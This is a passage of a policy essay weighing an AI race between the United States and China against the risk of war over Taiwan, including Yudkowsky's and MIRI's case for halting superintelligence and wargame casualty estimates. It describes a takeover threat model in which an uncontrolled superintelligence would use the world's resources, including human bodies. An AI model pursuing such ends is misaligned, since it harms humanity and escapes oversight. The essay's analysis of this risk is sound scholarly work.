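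In the paper's payoff tables, these dangers alone do not remove the incentive to race. The paper starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, a mutual race 2, and restraint against a racing rival 0. It then lowers the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to account for the dangers. This gives both countries more reason to want an agreement, but each would still get 4 by breaking it alone. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy only after also lowering the 4 to 3, on the grounds that winning is unlikely to bring a decisive advantage.

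If racing alone and mutual restraint both have a payoff of 3, though, racing is never worse than restraint and is better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. Their argument works only if the payoff of racing alone is below 3. There is a good case for lowering it further, because a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI or provoke an attack. Their tables count these dangers only against a mutual race.

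Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government races despite the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it does not build, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers as bad as its own loss of control, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build. Restraint becomes the better choice if an agreement can reduce the chance that China builds to below 10%.

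The example leaves out war. If racing also added more than ten percentage points to the chance of a war as bad as losing control, the United States would do better to hold back even without an agreement. For a less destructive war, the increase would have to be proportionally larger.

### How the race could reach Taiwan

Rendall and colleagues connect the race to Taiwan in two sentences, at the end of a paragraph on preventive war. They mention the island's chips and disputed status, and say that a race would increase "the chances of a Taiwan Strait crisis tipping over into war." They give no probability for a crisis or a war, and do not say whether competition over chips or general hostility would add more to the risk.

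Another argument against racing is that AI would make any crisis harder to manage. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could disagree about which was stronger and both go to war expecting to win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. Faster weapons would also leave leaders less time to decide. Each of these could turn a crisis over Taiwan into a war, even if the crisis began for reasons unrelated to AI. But countries could develop the same military systems more slowly without racing, so racing is responsible for only part of this danger.

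Some scholars doubt that AI would undermine nuclear deterrence. James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues, who report his argument, reply that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make leaders quick to strike. In another chapter of the same volume, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could make relations between nuclear powers more stable.

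Paul Triolo describes a more direct route to war in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). If Beijing believed that American companies using TSMC's chips were close to AGI, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider. He thinks the perception that the other side is ahead could matter more than the facts, because neither government would be sure how close the other was. Rendall and colleagues cite his essay as one of three sources for their sentence about the Taiwan Strait, so the two should not count as independent evidence.

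The timing makes this route less plausible. Triolo himself wrote in 2025 that both countries already had the computing power for at least two more generations of models. If American companies were months from AGI, attacking Taiwan would do little to stop them, because the chips already in American data centres would keep running. Cutting off the chip supply would make more sense several years earlier, when a shortage could still slow the United States down, but Chinese leaders would then be less sure that American companies were going to reach AGI.

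Triolo also blames American export controls for the danger, along with the belief that the first country to reach AGI will dominate, so his argument cannot show how much danger would remain if the United States slowed down but kept the controls. He wants Washington to ease some of the controls, particularly those on hardware for running already-trained models, and to open talks with Beijing on AGI. The two governments have since agreed to an AI dialogue. He also wants companies to publish their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. This would ease Beijing's fear of secret American progress, but it would give away much of the American lead, and nobody could withdraw a published model that turned out to be dangerous.

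### If the lead would be modest

The internal critique applies only to people who accept both of its premises. An advocate of racing who expects AGI to bring a modest lead can avoid it. If Chinese leaders also expected a modest lead, they would have little reason to risk a war over it, and a less powerful AI would be less dangerous to its owner. But the advocate would also have much less reason to race because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, the loser would not be at the winner's mercy and might eventually catch up.

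Racing may produce only a modest lead. A country one generation of AI ahead of its rival may not be able to dominate it, and might need to be many generations ahead. The rival could steal its models or sabotage its data centres before it got that far. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics could limit how quickly AI helps to make them.

Some reasons to compete would remain, such as economic growth, better weapons and perhaps a stronger deterrent against an attack on Taiwan. Katzke and Futerman do not object to seeking a general technological advantage over China, which they distinguish from a race to superintelligence. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a modest lead reduces what a country gains by accelerating. A smaller danger would then be enough to justify restraint, although the danger might also shrink if the AI were less powerful.

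The critique still applies if an advocate argues that a decisive advantage is unlikely but so important that the United States should race as insurance. If the chance of a decisive advantage is only 10%, the expected benefit of getting it first is a tenth of what it would be if the advantage were certain, but so is the expected harm of losing control of an AI that strong. If racing is a bad choice when the advantage is certain, a lower probability does not by itself make it a good one.

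The risk of war depends on what Beijing believes. Washington might race for modest gains while Chinese leaders read Amodei's 2024 call for "robust military superiority" and conclude that the aim is to dominate them. They might then consider an attack to prevent an advantage that the United States was never going to have. American supporters of racing who expect only a modest lead therefore can't fully escape the critique unless they can persuade Beijing to expect the same.

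Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, however large the lead would be and whatever course AI development takes. Washington could do this while racing or holding back. If it worked, a Chinese lead would be less frightening and the case for racing weaker.

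## Two further views, that war is worth risking to stop superintelligence and that AI decides little here

Aschenbrenner would accept a greater risk of war to win the race, and his critics want restraint partly to avoid that risk. But people who are very afraid of AI do not always put peace first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would risk a nuclear war to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Others think the choice between war and Chinese AGI leadership is largely imagined, either because China is not racing or because a war over Taiwan would have little to do with AI.

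### Yudkowsky's case for risking war

In March 2023, Yudkowsky refused to sign the open letter calling for a six-month pause because, he wrote in TIME, it asked for too little. He expects everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds a superhumanly capable AI under anything like present conditions. Developers do not know how to make such a system care about people, and one that did not care would use the world's resources, including human bodies, for its own purposes. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one. AI research took more than 60 years to reach the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky thinks making superintelligence safe could take at least half that long.

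He therefore wants an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and keep lowering the limit on computing power as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wants governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange".

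VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported this as a call to threaten countries with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky rejected that reading in an addendum to the essay. He wants conventional strikes and still supports the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, but he would carry out a strike even if the target country had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. If the target carried out that threat, it would be the one to start the nuclear war, but the war would be just as deadly.

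Yudkowsky and Aschenbrenner both think something would be worse than war, but they want opposite things. Aschenbrenner fears that the wrong country will control superintelligence, while Yudkowsky thinks that no country could control it and that an American victory would kill Americans too. Yudkowsky rates the danger higher than almost anyone does, so he accepts a risk of war that many advocates of restraint would not. A high estimate of AI danger is therefore a reason to stop AI, but it supports keeping the peace only if AI can be stopped peacefully.

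Some invented numbers show how much depends on the estimate. Suppose that extinction would be eight times as bad as a general exchange, meaning large-scale nuclear strikes on both homelands. That is roughly right if the exchange killed a billion people and we count only people alive today. A strike on a data centre is then worthwhile if the added risk of a general exchange is less than eight times the extinction risk that the strike removes:

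| Extinction risk removed by the strike | Highest acceptable added risk of a general exchange |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% |
| 10 points | 80% |
| 12.5 points or more | any, even 100% |

A reader commenting on a repost of the essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* made a similar point: "If the risk is ~1%, we mostly all agree Yudkowsky's proposals are deranged." The reader thought everyone would agree with Yudkowsky if the risk were 50% or more. But the left-hand column gives the risk that a strike removes, which may be much smaller than the total risk. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50% but expects bombing one data centre to remove only a fiftieth of it, because the work would continue elsewhere, is in the first row with someone who puts the risk at 1%.

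### The Institute's draft agreement

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They limit the claim to superintelligence built with anything remotely like today's techniques and understanding of AI, which leaves open the possibility that people could one day build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI then worked out what a ban might look like. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

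The main limits are on training compute, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. People could keep using existing AI, but the coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms, since these could make a small training run as dangerous as a large one is now.

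The coalition would enforce the limits by finding existing AI chips through intelligence work, power-consumption data and whistleblowers, and by tracking new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure, and countries that refused to join could face economic sanctions. Scher and colleagues believe that a sufficiently worried coalition could bring in other potential developers or "sufficiently suppress" their work. That phrase could cover anything from a chip embargo to the airstrikes in Yudkowsky's essay.

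The risk of war over Taiwan depends heavily on whether China joins this plan. If Beijing joins, the United States and China would enforce the plan together, and any strike would probably fall on a third country. In Yudkowsky's example, Britain, the United States and China act together against Russia. If Beijing refuses, the most important rogue data centres would be Chinese, and bombing them would start a war between China and the United States. If the Chinese government came to share Yudkowsky's beliefs while Washington kept racing, it would have the same reason to attack American data centres or the Taiwanese factories that supply them.

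MIRI itself does not recommend relying on attacks of this kind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an earlier report from its researchers, rejects as too dangerous a world in which countries use sabotage and deterrence to slow each other's AI development. It rejects light regulation and an attempt by one country to control AI development worldwide for the same reason, and recommends only a halt. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a halt does not exist, and that their agreement would give up the American lead. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

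### Objections to the use of force

Critics of the essay pointed out that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky agrees that attacking a non-signatory would be extraordinary, but he cites Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. He thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. The strike is a reasonable precedent for attacking a dangerous facility in a country that has not agreed to give it up, but a poor one for attacking a nuclear power, because Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

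Yudkowsky also argues that announcing the policy in advance would make war less likely, since he thinks both world wars began partly because governments were unclear about what they would fight over. The American policy on Taiwan, strategic ambiguity, takes the opposite approach. His argument has some force, because a country that knew its data centre would be bombed might not build it. But the warning would have to be credible, and a government might well doubt that its rivals would risk nuclear retaliation to destroy a data centre.

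Another objection is that the time gained might not make AI safer. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that alignment research is almost inseparable from research that makes AI more capable. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no remotely general system to study and worked on theory, without much success. If a halt recreated those conditions, governments would have risked war only to postpone the danger.

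A halt beginning now would leave researchers with much better systems to study than they had before 2020, and MIRI's plan would keep those systems running. Amodei now favours slowing down for a similar reason. But if alignment and capabilities are as hard to separate as the critics think, MIRI's ban on improving algorithms would still stop some of the work needed to end the halt safely.

Enforcement would also get harder with time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. A coalition can monitor a few hundred large data centres, and perhaps bomb one, but it could not police every office with a rack of computers. The research restrictions are meant to delay those algorithms. If they failed, the coalition would be accepting a risk of war for less and less protection.

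By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, then, force would not be justified if extinction were very unlikely. Nor would it be justified if strikes and research bans could not delay superintelligence until someone learned to build it safely, which could be true even if he is right about the danger.

### Whether China is racing

Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, a premise that supporters of racing share with many of their critics. In a 2026 book chapter, "The most dangerous fiction", he concludes that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He thinks the story is dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling.

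One of his co-authors sets out much of the evidence in the Transformer article on how Silicon Valley sold the race to Washington. China's AI+ Initiative, the government's most detailed AI strategy, is mainly about using AI across the economy and coping with an ageing population, and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has not tried to bring the country's computing power under central control, which a serious state programme to build AGI would require, according to the article.

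The companies also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that building ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute for AGI research, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

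American claims about China's intentions have been wrong before. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

There is also evidence that China is interested in AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. In October 2025 NBC News reported that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence", and Rendall and colleagues cite the article as a contrast to their own view. In March 2026 the government promised in its 15th Five-Year Plan to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, with less suggestion of a machine that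 surpasses people. Still, the plan goes further than the AI+ Initiative did.

Most of this evidence does not show whether China is unwilling or unable to race. Transformer quotes two specialists who attribute China's emphasis on practical uses partly to a shortage of advanced chips and money. If export controls are the reason Chinese companies are not spending like American ones, they might start to do so once they had the chips. A secret military programme would not appear in a plan for the civilian economy, though its data centres would be hard to hide. The evidence is fairly good that Beijing had not made superintelligence a national goal by early 2026, but much weaker on what Beijing would do if it came to believe that superintelligence was close.

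China could also take the lead without trying to, if the United States stopped alone for longer than its lead of about six months. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore a better reason to slow down within that lead, or to seek an agreement, than to stop worrying about China leading in AGI.

If Chinese AGI leadership has only a 5% chance under restraint, racing can lower that chance by at most five points. This limit will not persuade someone who thinks Chinese leadership would be a hundred times as bad as a war, but it should matter to anyone with a less extreme view. Racing might also bring about what it is supposed to prevent. In 2025 the Trump administration published an AI plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance. A participant at a meeting in Shanghai later said that the plan had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

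Chinese leaders' scepticism about superintelligence may even help keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who dismiss it as science fiction will probably underestimate the danger of losing control, but are also less likely to start a preventive war over it, meaning a war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. If Chinese leaders came to take superintelligence seriously, they might want an agreement because they feared extinction, or attack because they feared American domination.

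### A war over Taiwan that comes before AGI

China might attack Taiwan before either government takes AGI seriously, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post by someone who claims no expertise on China. The post argues against AI forecasters who assume that any such war would be about AI. China is building special barges for landing troops and practising with civilian ferries. It holds exercises around Taiwan so often that it could quickly turn one into a blockade. Its armed forces want to be ready for a war over the island by 2027, their centenary, and its leaders may fear that slower growth and an ageing population will weaken them later. Xi is in his seventies and may want unification as his legacy. State propaganda at home presents Taiwanese "provocations" as a possible justification for military action.

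Chinese leaders could have all of these motives without having heard of AGI. But being ready for war in 2027 does not mean planning one. The post cites a prediction market that put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at about 37%, less than even. The warmer relations of autumn 2026 and Xi's interest in stability before the Party congress of October 2027 also count against an early attack.

The argument also depends on AGI being some way off. *Taiwan war timelines* relies on forecasts that put superintelligence in the 2030s, and says that readers who expect it to be well on the way before 2030 should give the argument less weight. Amodei's report that AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer of 2026 is a reason to give it less weight. If he is right, a crisis in 2028 or 2029 could come just as both governments begin to see AI as decisive.

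Even a crisis with no connection to AI could be more dangerous because of a race. Suppose that nationalism and military timing give a 20% chance of a serious Taiwan crisis under either policy. Under restraint, half of such crises would become a US–China war. Under racing, 60% would, because the two governments trust each other less and Washington is more anxious about its chips. These numbers are inventions too:

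- chance of war under restraint: 0.20 × 0.50 = 10%
- chance of war under racing: 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%

Racing adds two percentage points to the risk of war here, although it causes none of the crises. Anyone who concludes that racing adds almost nothing to the risk would have to show that it neither starts crises nor affects how they end. A war that began very soon, before racing had changed much, would come closest to meeting both conditions.

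An early war would also change the AI race. *Taiwan war timelines* cites one estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a much more pessimistic one that world processor production would fall to its early-2000s level for perhaps 15 years. The United States might keep its lead in computing power, because China depends on Taiwanese chips too and would lose access to American ones. But even though Beijing wants Taiwan for reasons other than AI, it might use a blockade to extract a settlement that gave it TSMC's technology or looser export controls. The United States could then lose much of the lead it had raced to build.

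## How many people a Taiwan war would kill, with and without nuclear weapons

A blockade of Taiwan might kill a few dozen people, while a general nuclear exchange between the United States and China could kill hundreds of millions. "A war over Taiwan" can mean either, so anyone weighing the added risk of war against the danger of a Chinese lead in AGI has to say which they mean. Most public estimates come from wargames, which are better for exploring how a war could unfold than for estimating how likely each outcome is.

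### A conventional invasion

The most detailed figures for a war without nuclear weapons come from *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham 2023), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organization in Washington. It describes 24 runs of a game in which China invades Taiwan in 2026. Players moved the forces, and fixed rules decided the results of the fighting. The designers based some rules on past operations, such as the landings at Normandy and Okinawa, and others on weapons' performance, such as how many ballistic missiles it takes to cover an airport. Most runs covered about three weeks of war.

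In the base scenario, which used the assumptions the designers thought most likely, Taiwan resists, the United States joins in quickly, and US aircraft fly from bases in Japan. China lost decisively in two of the three runs, and the third was a stalemate turning against it. In every run, the defenders sank at least 90% of the invasion fleet, which left the Chinese troops ashore dependent on supplies from the air.

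Most of the other runs made things harder for the defenders. For example, American forces arrived late, Taiwanese units reacted slowly, or an important American missile could not hit ships at sea. These runs usually ended in stalemate, and none gave China a clear victory, though the most extreme cases, including one in which Taiwan fights alone, are treated separately.

Average losses in the base scenario were heavy on every side:

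| Side | Troops killed | Combat aircraft lost | Major ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 3,200 | 270 | 17 |
| Japan | no figure | 112 | 26 |
| Taiwan | 1,200–2,300 (army only) | about half its air force | 26 |
| China | about 10,000 | 155 | 138 |

The American figure comes from Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost*. The Chinese figure combines about 7,000 casualties on land, a third of them deaths, with 15,000 soldiers lost at sea. The authors assume half of those lost at sea were killed. Most of the 30,000 or so Chinese soldiers still on the island would probably have become prisoners.

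The Taiwanese figure is a range because Cancian and colleagues put the army's casualties at about 3,500 in one place and imply about 7,000 in another. The higher number seems more likely, because Taiwan had about 6,000 casualties in a single week in two runs with assumptions that favoured the defenders.

These deaths total about 15,000, excluding the crews of the Taiwanese and Japanese ships and anyone killed after the runs ended. In the harder runs, which lasted three weeks on average instead of two, ground casualties rose to 17,000 Chinese and 22,000 Taiwanese because more Chinese units got ashore. The authors expect a full campaign to take months, with the worst ground fighting coming after most runs ended.

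The largest omission is Taiwanese civilian deaths. The study describes an island without electricity or basic services, but does not estimate how many of its 23 million people would die from bombardment, street fighting, or lack of food and medical care. The criterion for each run was whether Taiwan kept its autonomy, which deliberately excluded economic damage.

Greitens, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *If China Attacks Taiwan*, a study for the German Marshall Fund, do include civilians. They consider an invasion that fails after several months of heavy fighting, with these losses:

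| Side | Military | Civilian |
|---|---|---|
| China | 100,000 | none given |
| Taiwan | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| United States | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Japan | 1,000 | 500 |

The numbers in the table are assumptions, which the contributors received in advance so that they could work out how such a war would affect China. Taiwan's numbers are also for "casualties", a word that usually includes the wounded. If everyone in the table died, the war would kill about 207,500 people. If only a third did, the share that CSIS assumed for ground combat, it would kill about 69,000.

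Even 50,000 civilian casualties could be an underestimate. Taiwan imports most of its food and nearly all its fuel, and China's navy would surround it from the first day. A long siege could kill more people through hunger and failing hospitals than the fighting did. Both studies assume that Taiwan fights on, but an early surrender could keep deaths far below any of these figures.

### A blockade, and the cost to the world economy

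Greitens and colleagues also consider a smaller conflict, in which China imposes a "quarantine" on Taiwan's main ports for several weeks. American warships escort merchant ships through it without incident, and both sides then agree to back down. Dozens of Chinese and Taiwanese service members die in clashes at sea and in the air, but nobody from any other country is killed.

The low death toll estimate assumes that nobody fires on the escorts. If China sank an American destroyer, the blockade could quickly turn into a conventional war at sea. A blockade that kept out food and fuel for months could also kill civilians without any fighting.

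A war over Taiwan would also kill people far from the fighting, through the economic damage it caused. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of a year's output, and that a blockade would cost about half as much. Much of the loss would come from the interruption of Taiwan's chip production, which would also affect the AI race. There is no reliable way to estimate how many people a worldwide slump of that size would kill, but it would leave some poor families without enough food or medicine, and a count of war casualties would not include the resulting deaths.

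### The CSIS–MIT nuclear game

Players in the first CSIS game could not use nuclear weapons, according to a Breaking Defense (2022) article on an early round. The same three designers then worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a version set in 2028 that allowed nuclear weapons, and ran it 15 times. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, 2024) describes the rules and summarizes each run.

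The 85 participants played regional military commanders for China, Japan and the United States, and the American team also controlled Taiwan's forces. They could use conventional weapons freely, but needed permission from their national leaders, played by the organizers, to use nuclear ones. The organizers approved every request because they wanted to observe as many kinds of nuclear use as possible, but did not tell the players they would. After each turn, a team could offer the other side a ceasefire, and play continued until the two sides settled or a general nuclear exchange broke out.

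Nuclear weapons went off in ten of the 15 runs. In two of these, China exploded them only at high altitude, where the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics without a blast on the ground, or in a test. That leaves eight runs in which somebody used them to destroy targets:

| Furthest extent of nuclear use | Runs | How the runs ended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Three Chinese withdrawals, one Chinese enclave, one unresolved |
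| High-altitude bursts or a test | 2 | Two Chinese withdrawals |
| Targets on Taiwan, sometimes with a demonstration elsewhere | 3 | Two Chinese enclaves, one return to the pre-war position |
| Strikes on both countries' territory, short of all-out attacks on cities | 2 | Two Chinese enclaves |
| All-out attacks on cities | 3 | No settlement |

An enclave means that the ceasefire left Chinese troops holding part of Taiwan. Neither side won a complete victory in any run.

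China struck first in seven of the eight runs in which nuclear weapons were used. The China teams had usually done well for a couple of weeks, then lost so many ships that they could no longer supply the troops they had landed. By weeks three to five, they faced the surrender of tens of thousands of soldiers, which they feared the Communist Party might not survive. Twelve of the 15 runs reached such a crisis. In seven, the China team chose to "gamble for resurrection", using nuclear weapons in the hope of rescuing an invasion that had failed.

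In the eighth run the United States struck first, also because its team thought it was losing. Early losses that the organizers considered normal had shocked the players, who would probably have won without nuclear weapons. They fired more than a thousand warheads at China's nuclear forces, expecting China to give in, but China retaliated against the United States and kept its enclave.

A successful conventional defence of Taiwan created most of the nuclear danger. A failing invasion led China teams to use nuclear weapons in the later game, though the same situation looks reassuring in the 2023 game. Cancian therefore recommends that the United States prepare face-saving ways for China to withdraw, even though China would have just attacked a democracy.

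American conventional strikes on the Chinese mainland, another supposed trigger, never led a China team to seriously consider a nuclear reply. The larger American arsenal did not deter China either. In *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal*, Matthew Cancian (2025), one of the game's designers, reports that the teams that used nuclear weapons were willing to do so whether the United States could hit back with 300 warheads or 1,000. He uses this result to argue against building more American warheads.

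### How the nuclear runs escalated, and how many people they killed

In one of the worst runs, China used a single nuclear weapon against the Taiwanese leadership's bunker in Taipei 12 days into the war, killing about 80,000 civilians. The United States kept fighting with conventional weapons. Nine days later, China threatened Japan with nuclear weapons unless it left the war, and the American team struck the Chinese city of Ningbo to show its resolve. China replied with a general attack on American cities.

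In another run, the nuclear exchange stayed limited. China fired three large warheads at Taiwanese ground forces, and the United States used ten smaller ones to destroy the Chinese troops on the island. With its invasion defeated, China accepted a return to the pre-war position after the United States promised not to recognize Taiwanese independence. The American team responded this way only once, so this is weak evidence that such a response would work again.

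Even nuclear strikes aimed at soldiers killed far more civilians than soldiers. A salvo against Taiwanese ground forces killed or wounded an estimated 6,000 to 38,000 troops. Civilian deaths on Taiwan ranged from about 80,000 with fewer than ten low-yield weapons to 350,000 with four or five large warheads or about 35 small ones. More civilians died because soldiers spread out and dig in, while civilians have little protection and even Taiwan's countryside is fairly crowded.

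Attacks on nuclear forces killed many more. The thousand-warhead American strike would probably have killed at least 10 million people in China immediately, and several times as many later through radiation and other causes. China's retaliation caused several million civilian casualties in the United States. Cancian does not include this run among the three "conflagrations", because it ended in a settlement before all-out attacks on cities. It still counts as a general exchange, because both homelands suffered large-scale strikes. The other run in the same row of the table was smaller, but Cancian says that in both runs China destroyed American cities as a way of bargaining.

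In the three conflagrations, hundreds of millions of Chinese civilians would have died from the immediate effects alone. There is no matching figure for Americans. The designers assumed that in 2028 China would have about 840 warheads and the United States about 1,550. Most Chinese warheads would be in storage at the start of the war, and an American first strike could destroy most of them. The surviving warheads could destroy 10 to 30 American cities. After a few weeks of preparation, China could threaten hundreds of cities.

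China's arsenal is growing towards the size in the game. The Pentagon put it at about 500 warheads in May 2023 and projected 1,000 by 2030, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated at least 600 in January 2025. Neither estimate measures how many warheads could be ready to fire at the start of a war. The growth rules out the hope, held by some Americans, that a first strike could spare the United States serious retaliation.

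### The Heritage exercise

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organization in Washington, reached a more hopeful conclusion about escalation. In October 2025 it ran one exercise with 15 participants, set in 2030 and starting three weeks into a Chinese invasion. *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports as one of its main findings that nuclear escalation "could be contained" below a large-scale strategic exchange.

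This time China was winning the conventional war and saw no need for nuclear weapons. The American team was running out of precision munitions and jet fuel. In the fourth and last turn, it used nuclear bombs and cruise missiles against Chinese air bases, some of them on the mainland. The exercise ended before China could reply.

The finding that escalation could be contained therefore rests on what the players preferred and expected. Both teams wanted to hit military targets and avoid cities, and in three-quarters of their survey answers, the players agreed that nuclear use could stay within the region. But the China team also said that it would certainly have retaliated in some way, and would have considered nuclear airbursts over air bases in the continental United States. Keay and Peters expect that another turn would have brought a large-scale nuclear exchange, which does not seem to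 support the finding that escalation could be contained.

The account of the Heritage exercise presents the American strike as a calculated attempt to remove Chinese air power, unlike the desperate gambles in the CSIS–MIT game. The difference seems smaller than that. In both games, the side that used nuclear weapons first believed it was losing, and all the Heritage participants agreed that imminent conventional defeat could justify using them. If that is right, which side is likely to use them first depends mainly on who is losing the conventional war. The American players at Heritage concluded that striking the Chinese beachhead earlier would have served them better, but the China team had promised to retaliate against any nuclear strike, including one on the beachhead.

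Other exercises suggest that the length of the war also affects the risk of nuclear use. In the two exercises described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargame Report*, neither side thought early nuclear use was necessary, although both China teams made early nuclear threats to try to keep the United States out. After two exercises on a long war, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) found that limited nuclear use would appeal to China and be hard for the United States to manage. A quick settlement would probably be the best protection against nuclear use.

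### Why eight runs out of 15 does not mean a 53% chance

Cancian warns against dividing eight by 15 and concluding that a war over Taiwan has a 53% chance of turning nuclear. The designers built the game to study the military reasons for using nuclear weapons, and several of their choices made nuclear use more common.

The game's most important limitation was that the organizers approved every request to use nuclear weapons. Real presidents and party leaders would have to consider the reaction at home and abroad, and might well refuse. If they approved one request in five, a rate chosen only for illustration, the eight runs with nuclear use would fall to about 1.6, or 11% of the total. The result therefore depends heavily on leaders' decisions, which the game left out. Nuclear powers have fought many wars since 1945 without using a nuclear weapon.

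The game also started from a dangerous situation, in which China had already invaded and the United States had joined the war. Its rules then tended to produce early Chinese success followed by failure. Many wars over Taiwan would be different. The United States might stay out, Taiwan might surrender, or China might choose a blockade, in which Cancian thinks nuclear use is less likely. An estimate based on the game should therefore apply only to an invasion in which American forces fight, and the estimate for wars over Taiwan in general should be smaller.

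The players also differed from the people they represented. Only about a quarter of the players on the China teams were China experts. Several experts said that Beijing would find a nuclear attack on Taiwan abhorrent because it considers the Taiwanese its own people. The players knew that nobody would die, which may have made them quicker to use nuclear weapons and slower to stop once cities were burning.

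The CSIS–MIT game could also understate the danger. Real leaders might use nuclear weapons to shock an enemy even when their commanders saw no military advantage in it. A panicking government could misread a missile launch. Russia or North Korea could take advantage of the war, which neither did in the game.

Fifteen runs is also a small sample. Even if the runs had been drawn at random from all possible wars, eight out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 79% (the 95% confidence interval). More runs would narrow that range but wouldn't correct the assumptions. The Heritage Foundation (2026) has had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play through each of its scenarios 100 times, randomly varying alliance cohesion, appetite for risk and other conditions. If 30 of 100 runs turned nuclear, that would measure fairly precisely how the model behaves under Heritage's assumptions,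 but it would be weak evidence of how Xi Jinping or an American president would behave.

Forecasters instead directly estimate the probability of a specified event. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) argues that forecasting can help governments understand and manage escalation. Forecasters can allow for political restraint in a way the game did not. But they have almost no record to learn from, because the closest precedents, the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969 and the 1999 Kargil war between India and Pakistan, were much smaller than an invasion of Taiwan would be.

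A single number would be hard to defend on this evidence. If China invades and American forces fight, a chance of nuclear use as low as 5% or as high as 50% seems possible. The low end relies on the long record of nuclear restraint, and the high end on the pressure that a failing invasion would put on Chinese leaders. The chance of a general nuclear exchange must be lower, because some nuclear wars would stop short of one. Three of the eight runs with nuclear use did so, and a fourth arguably did, but this is even weaker evidence than the count of eight out of 15.

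### Soot, famine and extinction

Smoke from burning cities could kill far more people than the blast, heat and radiation described so far. If the fires carry enough soot into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out, it can block sunlight for years and cause harvests to fail in countries that took no part in the war.

Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Nature Food*, estimated how six amounts of soot, from 5 million to 150 million tonnes, would affect crops, livestock and fisheries. They assumed that international trade in food would stop. In the smallest case, India and Pakistan hit each other's cities with 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, and roughly 255 million people are without food after two years. More than two billion people could die after a larger war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

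They did not model a war between the United States and China. If the two countries fired several hundred warheads at cities, the amount of soot might be between the smallest and largest cases. But the number of warheads alone is a poor guide, because a warhead exploding over a missile silo in a desert starts much less fire than one over a city. The same arsenal could cause a famine or very little cooling, depending on its targets.

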